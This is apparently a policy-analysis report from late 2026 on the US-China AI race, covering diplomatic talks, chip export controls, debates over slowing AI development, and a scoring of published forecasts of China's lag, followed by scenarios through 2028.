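On 25 and 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), their texts nearly match, except that the US text uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the technology. Neither quoted text mentions slowing development.

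The planned AI incident channel would need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for warning the other. An AI agent breaking into foreign websites would be a likely trigger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

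Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its restrictions on chip rental. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks promised for November.

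None of this is progress towards a joint slowdown. At the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that could "control or restrain" the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported. But Beijing has its own reasons to worry. In September, its minister of state security named Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, according to The Korea Times.

### Can one side afford restraint?

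Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, but that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. Export controls are meant to preserve that lead. Anthropic argued in May that stricter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It said that in a closer race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety work and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also pointed to weaker safety practice in China, where only three of 13 leading developers had published any results from safety tests as of 2025.

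The arithmetic supports Amodei for delays of a few weeks, even if China's progress doesn't depend on American models at all. A pause of six months or more would require either a larger US lead than most estimates show or good evidence that China can't advance far without those models.

Some critics think Amodei is offering far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near a canyon in thick fog, when he wants the car to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits would then add only 84 days, even if each halted progress completely. This is a strong objection to the wait as a safety measure, but it doesn't address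 the worry about China.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by racing at the front. A company can set an example on safety from second place, he argues, so it doesn't have to lead in order to have influence. This argument works better between American companies, which copy one another's practices to attract staff, than between two rival governments.

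Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. He also sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh those factors. How much of its lead a government can safely give up depends on what it expects a rival to do with a lead, which can't be determined from the length of the lag.

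Observers also disagree about whether a larger American lead would help the two countries agree to slow down together. Anthropic thinks a large American advantage gives the best prospects for talks. Chris McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. But the chip controls that would widen the lead also cause friction in the talks, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rental rule days before the Shenzhen meeting. AI Futures Project would prefer that both countries stop racing and accept an international framework, but it wants the chip controls enforced much more strictly if the race continues.

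## The published forecasts and how they have done

Several groups have predicted how far apart American and Chinese AI developers will be, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Few of these predictions are precise enough to score. The best known are scenarios, stories about how events could unfold, and a group may publish one without thinking it likely. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an event that outsiders can check, such as a 30% chance that a Chinese model will lead a named ranking on a given date.

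### Scenarios and stated odds

Stated odds are easy to score. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. An average over dozens of questions shows who forecasts well, but one bad score proves little, because an event with an 80% chance should not happen one time in five.

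Detailed scenarios do badly on this kind of test, because every added detail makes a story less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepted this trade-off in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the aim was to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when a particular one is unlikely. A single detail therefore can't refute a scenario or do much to confirm it, but readers can still score the separate claims that come with dates and quantities.

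### Predictions of a lag of a few months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed of these predictions. It came out on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, its domestic chips are about three years behind the best American designs, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by six months. China's leadership then starts to nationalise AI research. Companies begin sharing methods, data and chips, and almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies, who steal an OpenBrain model in 2027, believe at this point that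 they may get only one chance and have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

In an essay arguing that America would win, the AI Futures Project predicted that China would lag the United States by three to six months through 2028, based on the share of world compute that each country's leading project would have. In its scenario, China benefits from stolen models and methods but never closes the gap. The group also predicted that if Washington kept enforcing its chip controls as loosely as in 2025, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to nearly nothing by 2030. If Washington enforced them well, the United States would have a strong lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or later.

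The group has no AI models to sell. It mainly fears that developers will lose control of advanced AI, so a story about a dangerously close race suits its argument. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also has a forecasting record that others lack. By the group's account, he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before they took effect.

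Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, published *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* on 8 May 2025. It judged from public Elo ratings and the views of industry experts that Chinese models were three to six months behind US models and catching up. It also compared the two countries' funding, regulation, talent, adoption and compute, and found no area in which China clearly led. It concluded that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for any lasting period by 2030, Beijing's target date, although Chinese models might lead at times or in some sectors.

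The written standard of the US intelligence agencies defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45% chance. If Recorded Future used the word in that sense, its conclusion that a lasting Chinese lead was unlikely still left a sizeable chance of one.

The shortest forecast came from an exchange on X in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk, who owns the American developer xAI, wrote that China would have a comparable model "probably Q1", meaning early 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026). Neither man gave reasons or explained what would count as comparable. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, so Tang had a product to promote. Elsewhere he has been less optimistic, arguing that public releases make the gap look smaller than it is.

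The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) estimates that the gap is now two to three months, down from 12 to 14. It makes an implicit forecast by arguing that competitors can and will replicate advanced AI, and it draws a comparison with the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. On this view, withholding chips cannot preserve a lead.

### Scenarios built on policy and adoption

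*AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by OpenAI's investigations team, describes four possible futures over roughly two years. OpenAI listed it in its newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025), just before a January 2026 essay on the anniversary of DeepSeek's R1. The scenarios differ in how fast each country adds compute and whose AI the world adopts. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, China could win in two of them.

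| | The world mostly adopts American AI | The world increasingly adopts Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps adding compute quickly | America's AI Century | China's AI+ World |
| The American build-out slows | The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

In the scenario China's AI+ World, the United States keeps its lead in compute, but Chinese companies gain customers through lower prices, more customisable models and large-scale deployment. The worst case for America, Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, requires a combination of relief from export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. OpenAI attached no probabilities to the scenarios. It builds data centres and wants power and permits for them faster, and its best scenario is the one in which the United States removes those bottlenecks.

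On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and militaries. In the first, the US government blocks chip smuggling, overseas chip rental and unauthorised distillation of American models, and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China cannot match models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government fails to act or loosens its controls, and China stays a few months behind. China then gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling cheap, good-enough systems abroad.

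Anthropic's summary makes the second scenario sound worse than the paper does. In the summary, Chinese companies catch up with America and even overtake it, while in the paper they are still a few months behind. Testers measured a similar lag in 2026, so Anthropic's bad outcome is largely a continuation of the present with faster Chinese adoption.

Anthropic's good outcome, a Chinese lag of 12 to 24 months, would be a large change. If China was six months behind in July 2026 and American progress stays steady, a 12-month lag by July 2028 would require Chinese developers to make 18 months' worth of American progress in 24 months, or 75% of the American pace. A 24-month lag would require them to make only six months' worth, or 25%. The lower end of the range is plausible if the chip controls are effective. The upper end would require Chinese progress to slow drastically or American progress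 to speed up a great deal.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and both of its scenarios support the policies it already favored. This may explain its choice of scenarios, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong. Anthropic omits the case where Washington tightens its controls and China stays close anyway.

In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium Group, a research firm, looked further ahead. They divided the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to finished software, and compared China with a bloc they call the G7+ (the G7, the rest of the EU and several other partners). They found the bloc dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and software, and China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. They judged the two sides level on AI models, considering adoption as well as ability.

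They then wrote two extreme scenarios for 2035. In "Winning", the United States and its partners pool their markets, keep Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks and agree on tariffs that take effect automatically if Beijing withholds critical materials. In "Game Over", Washington relies on its lead in models and pressures its partners, who turn to Chinese capital and components. These are thought experiments, and nobody can score them until 2035. But the same report also forecast that China would have AI with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos "within months".

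### Odds on the United States and China

None of these forecasts gives a numerical probability that China will catch up or fall further behind. One of the few public estimates comes from a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, where the heads of several Chinese AI teams spoke. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes the event. Bloomberg reported that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years (by 2029 to 2031) at no more than 20%. Lin had reason to sound confident, which makes his pessimism more believable.

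Forecasting organisations could supply more figures like this. The best-known forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute are about when human-level AI will arrive, not which country will build it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also collects probability forecasts, and Lifland has the best all-time record on its leaderboard. But he and his co-authors gave their China predictions as single values within a story, so readers cannot tell whether they gave a six-month lag a 30% or a 70% chance.

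Forecasters' record on AI in general is mixed. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading developers by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating benchmark scores gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views, since people also disagree about what those scores mean in practice.

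### How AI 2027 did outside China

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed the 2025 predictions in its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The project had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

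The 65% figure is an average by category. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the category method because seven of the predictions concerned compute, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their choice is reasonable, and it made their own score worse.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland's personal forecasts were later still, with median dates for fully automated coding of 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

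This delay weakens the China forecast. By the group's own reasoning, China has a much better chance if the decisive period comes around 2030 instead of in 2027 and 2028, at least under weak export controls.

Evidence from later in 2026 fits the original schedule better. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year, and METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since the previous autumn. METR's figure measures progress from all causes, so the exact match is partly luck, but the estimate is evidence against dismissing the scenario as far too fast.

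### How the China predictions did

The written part of the authors' assessment does not evaluate the predictions about China, which plays little part in the story before mid-2026. The story's predictions about China for 2026 can now be tested in the same way.

*AI 2027* was close on China's lag behind the US, which most general estimates put at about five to eight months in mid-2026. The scenario compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones, so the lag on a like-for-like comparison might be somewhat longer than these estimates.

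The prediction that China would hold 12% of world compute was also about right. Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk gives 14% (2.8 million of 20 million H100 equivalents). Combining the later estimates from the Institute for Progress and Epoch AI gives 11% (4.6 million of 43 million). But the scenario has China getting its chips by smuggling, legal purchase and domestic production, and leaves out rental, which is one of the largest sources. Without rented chips, China's share falls to between 8 and 9%.

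The forecasts overestimated Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 950, new in 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. On that measure, China was more than three years behind the US.

AI 2027's boldest prediction for 2026 was a national merger of China's AI developers, which has not visibly happened. A secret project remains possible, but one that used half the country's AI chips would be hard to hide while Alibaba and Tencent were discussing their chip shortages with investors.

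| Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China about six months behind in mid-2026 | Estimates of about five to eight months | Right |
| *AI 2027*: China has about 12% of world compute in mid-2026 | 11 to 14% with rented chips, 8 to 9% without | Right, but omitted rental |
| *AI 2027*: Chinese chips about three years behind | Huawei's new chip is weaker than an Nvidia chip from 2022 | Too favourable to China |
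| *AI 2027*: Beijing begins merging AI developers in mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Apparently wrong |
| *AI 2027*: China steals a leading US model | Set in 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI Futures Project: lag of three to six months through 2028 | About five to eight months in mid-2026 | Slightly too short so far |
| Recorded Future: the lag is shrinking | The US lead on Arena grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026 | Wrong so far on user ratings |
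| Recorded Future: Chinese models sometimes lead | Kimi K3 ranked first for web pages in July 2026 | Right |
| Recorded Future: no lasting Chinese lead by 2030 | No Chinese lead overall | On course |
| Musk: a Chinese Fable 5-class model in early 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Fable 5.1 on one tracker in November | Probably too late on general tests |
| Tang: sooner than that | The same result | Probably right on general tests |
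| Goujon and colleagues: Mythos-level AI in China "within months" | K3 fell well short in hacking tests in July | Undecided |
| Anthropic: a 12 to 24 month lead if Washington acts | Washington restricted chip rental in November | Too early |
| OpenAI: four scenarios | Parts of two have happened | Can't be scored |

Whether Musk or Tang was right depends on what they meant by "Fable 5-class". Sebastian Raschka's tracker ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, which supports Tang's forecast, although the model came from Moonshot, not Tang's company. But scaling01's trend line reaches the similarly strong Mythos Preview in March 2027, which supports Musk's. If the term includes hacking, the ability that led Washington to restrict Fable 5 in June, neither has clearly been right. Goujon and colleagues had hacking in mind when they wrote of Mythos-level AI, so their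 forecast is unresolved for the same reason.

OpenAI named market share and domestic adoption as things to watch, but it didn't specify measures or thresholds that would settle which of its scenarios had arrived. American companies kept adding compute quickly in 2026, which fits both scenarios in the top row of its grid. On OpenRouter, Chinese models handled far more tokens than American ones, which suggests the AI+ World scenario. But American companies earned more revenue there and had most app downloads, which suggests America's AI Century.

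A forecast should also do better than a simple guess. Epoch AI put the average lag for 2023 to 2025 at seven months, so a guess in early 2025 that the lag would stay about the same would have been as accurate as the forecasts from AI 2027 and Recorded Future. Their accuracy for mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence that either group understands what drives the lag. A period when the lag changes will be a better test, and one may come in 2027 if the rental rule holds.

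### Recurring errors

Forecasters often generalised from one model. In May 2025, Recorded Future reasoned that efficient models like DeepSeek's R1 had probably reduced demand for very large clusters, and cited a report that Chinese data centres were running at about 20% of capacity. Eighteen months later, the heads of Tencent and Alibaba blamed a shortage of compute for slower model development. Attention was still on DeepSeek in early 2026, when The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026) reported heightened anticipation of a major release around the Lunar New Year in February. DeepSeek previewed V4 in late April, but the Chinese model that surprised people most that year was Moonshot's K3 in July.

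The lag also looks shortest on the day a strong Chinese model appears, then grows until the next one. K3 fell from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index in about two months. Comparing a low point in the lag with an earlier high point therefore exaggerates how fast China is catching up. The drop in the Asia Society's estimate, from between 12 and 14 months to two or three, is probably an example. The top of its earlier range equals the longest lag in Epoch's series, which ended in May 2024, and its new figure is well below most general estimates for 2026. Averaging over several releases and developers would avoid most of this error.

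Forecasters also tended to hold policy fixed. AI Futures Project expected China to keep smuggling chips about as successfully as before and to hold about the same share of world compute through 2027. It called weak American enforcement a conservative assumption, meaning one that favoured China. The US government has since changed its chip rules several times. Musk and scaling01 both made their forecasts before the rental rule, so neither forecast reflects its effects.

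Beijing's policy has been at least as hard to predict. In Anthropic's close-race scenario, China benefits from American chips bought under licence, but in 2026 Beijing effectively blocked imports of the H200. AI 2027 predicted a change in Chinese policy, but not the one that happened. Forecasts of hardware have done better, because companies publish their plans years ahead and factories take years to build. McGuire's high case for Huawei's 2026 output, 4% of Nvidia's, matches the current central estimate.

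Readers make a third mistake when they take a conditional scenario for a forecast. Anthropic argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if Washington acts, which is different from predicting one. To turn its claim into a forecast, one has to estimate how likely Washington is to act, and what happens if it doesn't:

P(long lead) = P(long lead if controls hold) × P(controls hold) + P(long lead if they fail) × P(controls fail)

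Suppose, for illustration, that strict controls have a 40% chance of lasting through 2028, and that a long lead has a 60% chance if they last and a 10% chance if they don't. The chance of a long lead is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. Somebody who agrees entirely with Anthropic about what controls can do could therefore still expect the race to stay close, because they doubt the controls will last.

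OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* describes four futures without giving their probabilities. A blog post that reprints it adds a commentary from a Chinese perspective and gives the four futures chances of 25%, 20%, 15% and 40%, with China's AI+ World the most likely. The percentages are the blogger's own judgement, but they appear below OpenAI's text, so a hurried reader could easily credit them to OpenAI.

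AI 2027 is a harder case because it was intended as a forecast, with "predictive accuracy" as its stated goal. Many readers took the title as a firm date, and in November 2025 its authors added a note saying that they didn't know when human-level AI would arrive. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, which means they thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it.

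## Four trajectories through 2028 and the signs that would tell them apart

By the end of 2028, the best Chinese model could be a year or more behind the best American one, roughly four to nine months behind, or almost level. The competition could also be interrupted by an agreement to slow down or by a conflict over Taiwan that cut off chips to both countries. These are lags on general tests such as CAISI's and Epoch's, because results in single subjects vary too much.

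JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two countries on seven dimensions, including hardware, energy, finance and military use. It describes hardware as the clearest American advantage, but one vulnerable to supply-chain problems. Fewer variables determine the lag over the next two years.

| Variable | A year or more | Four to nine months | Almost none | Negotiated slowdown | Taiwan conflict |
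|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Mostly lost | Partly replaced | Mostly kept | Depends on the deal | Mostly lost |
| Distillation | Mostly blocked | Continues, with more effort | Continues freely | Fewer new models to copy | Fewer new models to copy |
| Chinese chip output | Held back by memory | Grows slowly | Grows quickly | Grows slowly | Main source of new chips |
| H200 imports | Blocked | A trickle | Allowed | Could be part of the deal | Existing stocks only |
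| AI-assisted research | Helps American companies most | Helps both sides | Methods leak quickly | Both sides limit it | Short of chips |
| American progress | Speeds up | Steady | Slows | Slows by agreement | Slows for lack of chips |

### The lag grows to a year or more

The American restrictions on chip rental and distillation probably both have to hold for the lag to grow this much. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, and another from the Institute for Progress that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If both are right, blocking distillation completely would double the lag from about six and a half months to 13. Nobody outside the companies can check the distillation estimate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American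 models, though it was arguing for penalties on extraction.

Chinese developers' smaller budgets make the loss of rented chips harder to absorb. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The loss might disrupt post-training as well as large pretraining runs. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers are making the same shift, a chip shortage would delay both their intermediate and flagship releases.

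On this path, Moonshot loses most of its overseas clusters in the first quarter of 2027, and neither GLM-5.5 nor Kimi K4 appears. In the second quarter, Chinese developers mostly release upgrades to older base models, and Huawei has used up its stock of foreign memory. K4 arrives in the third quarter and matches an American model that is nearly a year old. By the fourth quarter, American developers are doing much of their research with models that outsiders can't use, and chips with CXMT's newest memory are only starting to reach Chinese data centres.

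The lag would double from six months to 12 by the end of 2027 only if China progressed at half the American pace. A doubling by the end of 2028 is more plausible, because it would require China to progress at three-quarters of the American pace.

Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but gave no figure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Anthropic thinks a gap of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington acts. The lag could last longer if engineers follow the computing power out of China, as a Shanghai investor quoted in the Hindustan Times worries they will.

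The best reason to doubt this forecast is that people have made it before and soon looked wrong. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results. But Moonshot built K3 while Chinese companies could still rent American chips freely, so its success doesn't show what those companies can do without the chips.

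### The lag stays between four and nine months

The lag stays in this range if Chinese companies can still use some restricted chips because BIS grants some licences, middlemen rent chips for Chinese customers, and Beijing lets some of the H200s in Hong Kong cross the border. Moonshot already plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors instead, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times.

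The lag would then rise and fall with each release. GLM-5.5 might appear late in the first quarter of 2027 and briefly reduce it to about six months. New American models and a delay to K4 would then raise it to eight or nine months in the second quarter. K4 would shorten it again in the summer, and the next American generation would lengthen it before the end of the year. Anyone who measured the lag only in May or only in August would draw the wrong conclusion.

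The record supports this path. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and noted that its unofficial score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. He attributed many of its gains to its size and thought that Moonshot could not soon repeat such a large increase. scaling01's trend lines also put the lag at about six months in July, and they show Chinese models never catching up.

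But the record comes from years in which Chinese developers could rent chips abroad and American companies did less to stop distillation. It also assumes that American developers keep to their old pace. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index and Z.ai's 16.2. If Anthropic sets the American pace and Z.ai the Chinese one, the lag grows by

12 × (1 − 16.2 / 25) ≈ 4.2 months a year

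A six-month lag would grow past nine months in less than a year. Without Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic's rate drops to 18.1 points and the lag grows by only about 1.3 months a year. The rapid growth in the lag therefore depends on one model, which Anthropic never put on general sale.

### The lag shrinks to almost nothing

SemiAnalysis makes the most careful argument for this path in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses tests suited to each era to measure how long open-weight models took to match its first leading closed model. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2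 after six months.

They conclude that the time halves with each era. Another halving would bring it to between two and a half and three months.

For the lag to shrink further, American companies would probably have to slow down while Chinese developers kept their access to chips and to the outputs of American models. In this trajectory, K4 arrives on schedule in the first quarter of 2027. In the second quarter, American developers hold back releases for safety work, which gives Chinese developers time to learn from the models already on sale. Beijing allows H200 imports in the third quarter, and Chinese developers begin training on them. In the fourth quarter, the two countries' trend lines cross on Artificial Analysis' index, as scaling01 projected in July, though scaling01 considers that index a poor guide to general ability.

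Others have claimed the gap is already very small. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow it to within "weeks". Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which doesn't convert into months. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at around 3% and called this the lowest on record. Stanford had published a gap of 2.7% six months earlier, so either the two used different measures or 3% was not a record low.

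Recent hacking tests are better evidence, because Chinese models had been weak at hacking. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reported in November that a Moonshot model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on one important cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material from the model's training data. In another November test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the Israeli company A Security had planted in new web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that this was the best result among the seven models tested. No developer could have trained on those applications. But the test included no Anthropic model, and it gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, which is easier than planning an attack from the start.

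The halving pattern rests on three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose both the eras and the tests. They say an American developer jumps ahead at the start of each era, so a new kind of model in 2027 would reopen the gap, even if Chinese developers then closed it faster than before. SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although K3 scores higher on their combined tests. Lin Junyang has published odds of at most 20% that a Chinese company overtakes the leading American developers by 2029 to 2031. Overtaking is harder than drawing level, but his forecast also runs past the end of 2028.

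### A negotiated slowdown

If both countries slowed equally, the gap in ability would stay about where it was. If only American companies slowed, the lag would shrink.

An agreement by the end of 2027 would need unusually fast diplomacy. In the first quarter, officials would have to staff the planned incident channel and agree on what triggers an alert. In the second quarter, they might exchange testing methods. A serious incident in the summer could then persuade both leaders to limit the largest training runs, and the first inspections could follow late in the year. Amodei wants global cooperation and the AI Futures Project wants an international framework, but neither has forecast an agreement on a schedule close to this one.

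Qian gives the strongest reason for doubt. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and she argues that people keep raising the target because they fear China's other advantages. For example, people cite a brain drain to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If she is right, people will keep using "get ahead first" as an argument against slowing down, however large the lead becomes.

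A deal could also cover chips instead of safety. JPMorganChase observes that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate against China while the United States depends on Chinese critical minerals. A bargain that traded minerals for chips would shorten China's lag without slowing AI development in either country.

### A conflict over Taiwan

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, and even those made in the United States have to be sent there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems rely on 150 partners in Taiwan and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip.

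Other dangers are more likely than an invasion of Taiwan. The latest unclassified US intelligence assessment, quoted in the Straits Times, is that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. Fakti.bg's *Blockade of Taiwan Strait Could Paralyze Global Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg column, describes a blockade, a quarantine or a system of inspections as more likely. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, has described how this could work without a war, according to a Russian-language summary on Centrasia. China would declare control of the sea and air around the island, insurers would withdraw, and shippers would stay away, much as they did from the Strait of Hormuz after Iran attacked tankers.

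If a quarantine of Taiwan began in January 2027 and lasted all year, electricity would be the first problem. Wccftech reported that Taiwan had enough liquefied gas for 11 days during the Iran war, and that TSMC uses more than a tenth of the island's electricity. But Taiwan also has at least three months of oil and many idle coal plants, according to Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk*. Chip production would therefore probably fall over several weeks, but exports could stop sooner.

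By the second quarter, buyers elsewhere would be running out of finished chips. Governments released oil from their reserves when Hormuz closed, but no such reserve exists for chips, according to Mint. There would also be few spare chips, since TSMC's chief executive has said that data centres are short of chips, not power, according to Stratechery. In the third quarter, American developers would have to move chips from serving customers to training new models. By the fourth, they would be relying almost entirely on better methods and the chips they already had.

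The effect on the two countries' compute can be estimated from 2026 figures. This assumes that Taiwan supplies all of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100 equivalents a year, and that China makes 500,000 a year with domestic memory, about what Huawei made in 2026.

| Compute | Outside China | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 38.4 million | 4.6 million | 8 to 1 |
| End of 2027, normal supply, no Chinese rental | About 61 million | About 6 million | 10 to 1 |
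| End of 2027, nothing from Taiwan | 38.4 million | 5.1 million | 7.5 to 1 |
| The same, and China also loses its rented chips | 39.4 million | 4.1 million | 9.6 to 1 |

A year without Taiwanese chips would leave the world outside China with over a third less compute than it would otherwise have, but would barely change the ratio of its compute to China's if China also lost its rented chips. Even a three-month halt would mean 5.75 million fewer H100 equivalents, more than China's whole stock. After a halt, the American lead would erode slowly because installed chips would keep running. If Chinese factories raised their output tenfold, to five million H100 equivalents a year, they would still need about seven years to close the gap.

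China would suffer too. It would get no new Nvidia chips by any route, and sanctions would probably cut off the foreign equipment that SMIC and CXMT need. But Beijing appears to be preparing for this. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring domestic companies from using overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced chips.

The length of the shortage would depend mostly on whether the factories survived. They could restart after a quarantine once fuel and materials arrived, but if a war destroyed them, replacing their output would take years. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the United States will make only about 10% of the world's chips by 2030, even with the projects under way. She also cites a 2022 industry forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output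 by 11%. A recession of that size would make it hard for developers to pay for new data centres even after chip supplies recovered.

The main reason to doubt this path is that it would damage China itself, since Taiwan is one of its largest trading partners. Xi may also believe that time is on his side, as The Straits Times suggests. Neither reason rules this path out, since many people thought Iran would never close the Strait of Hormuz.

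### Dated signs

The dates below come from official deadlines, companies' plans and published forecasts where these exist. The other dates and the thresholds are judgements about what would be surprising enough to change one's mind.

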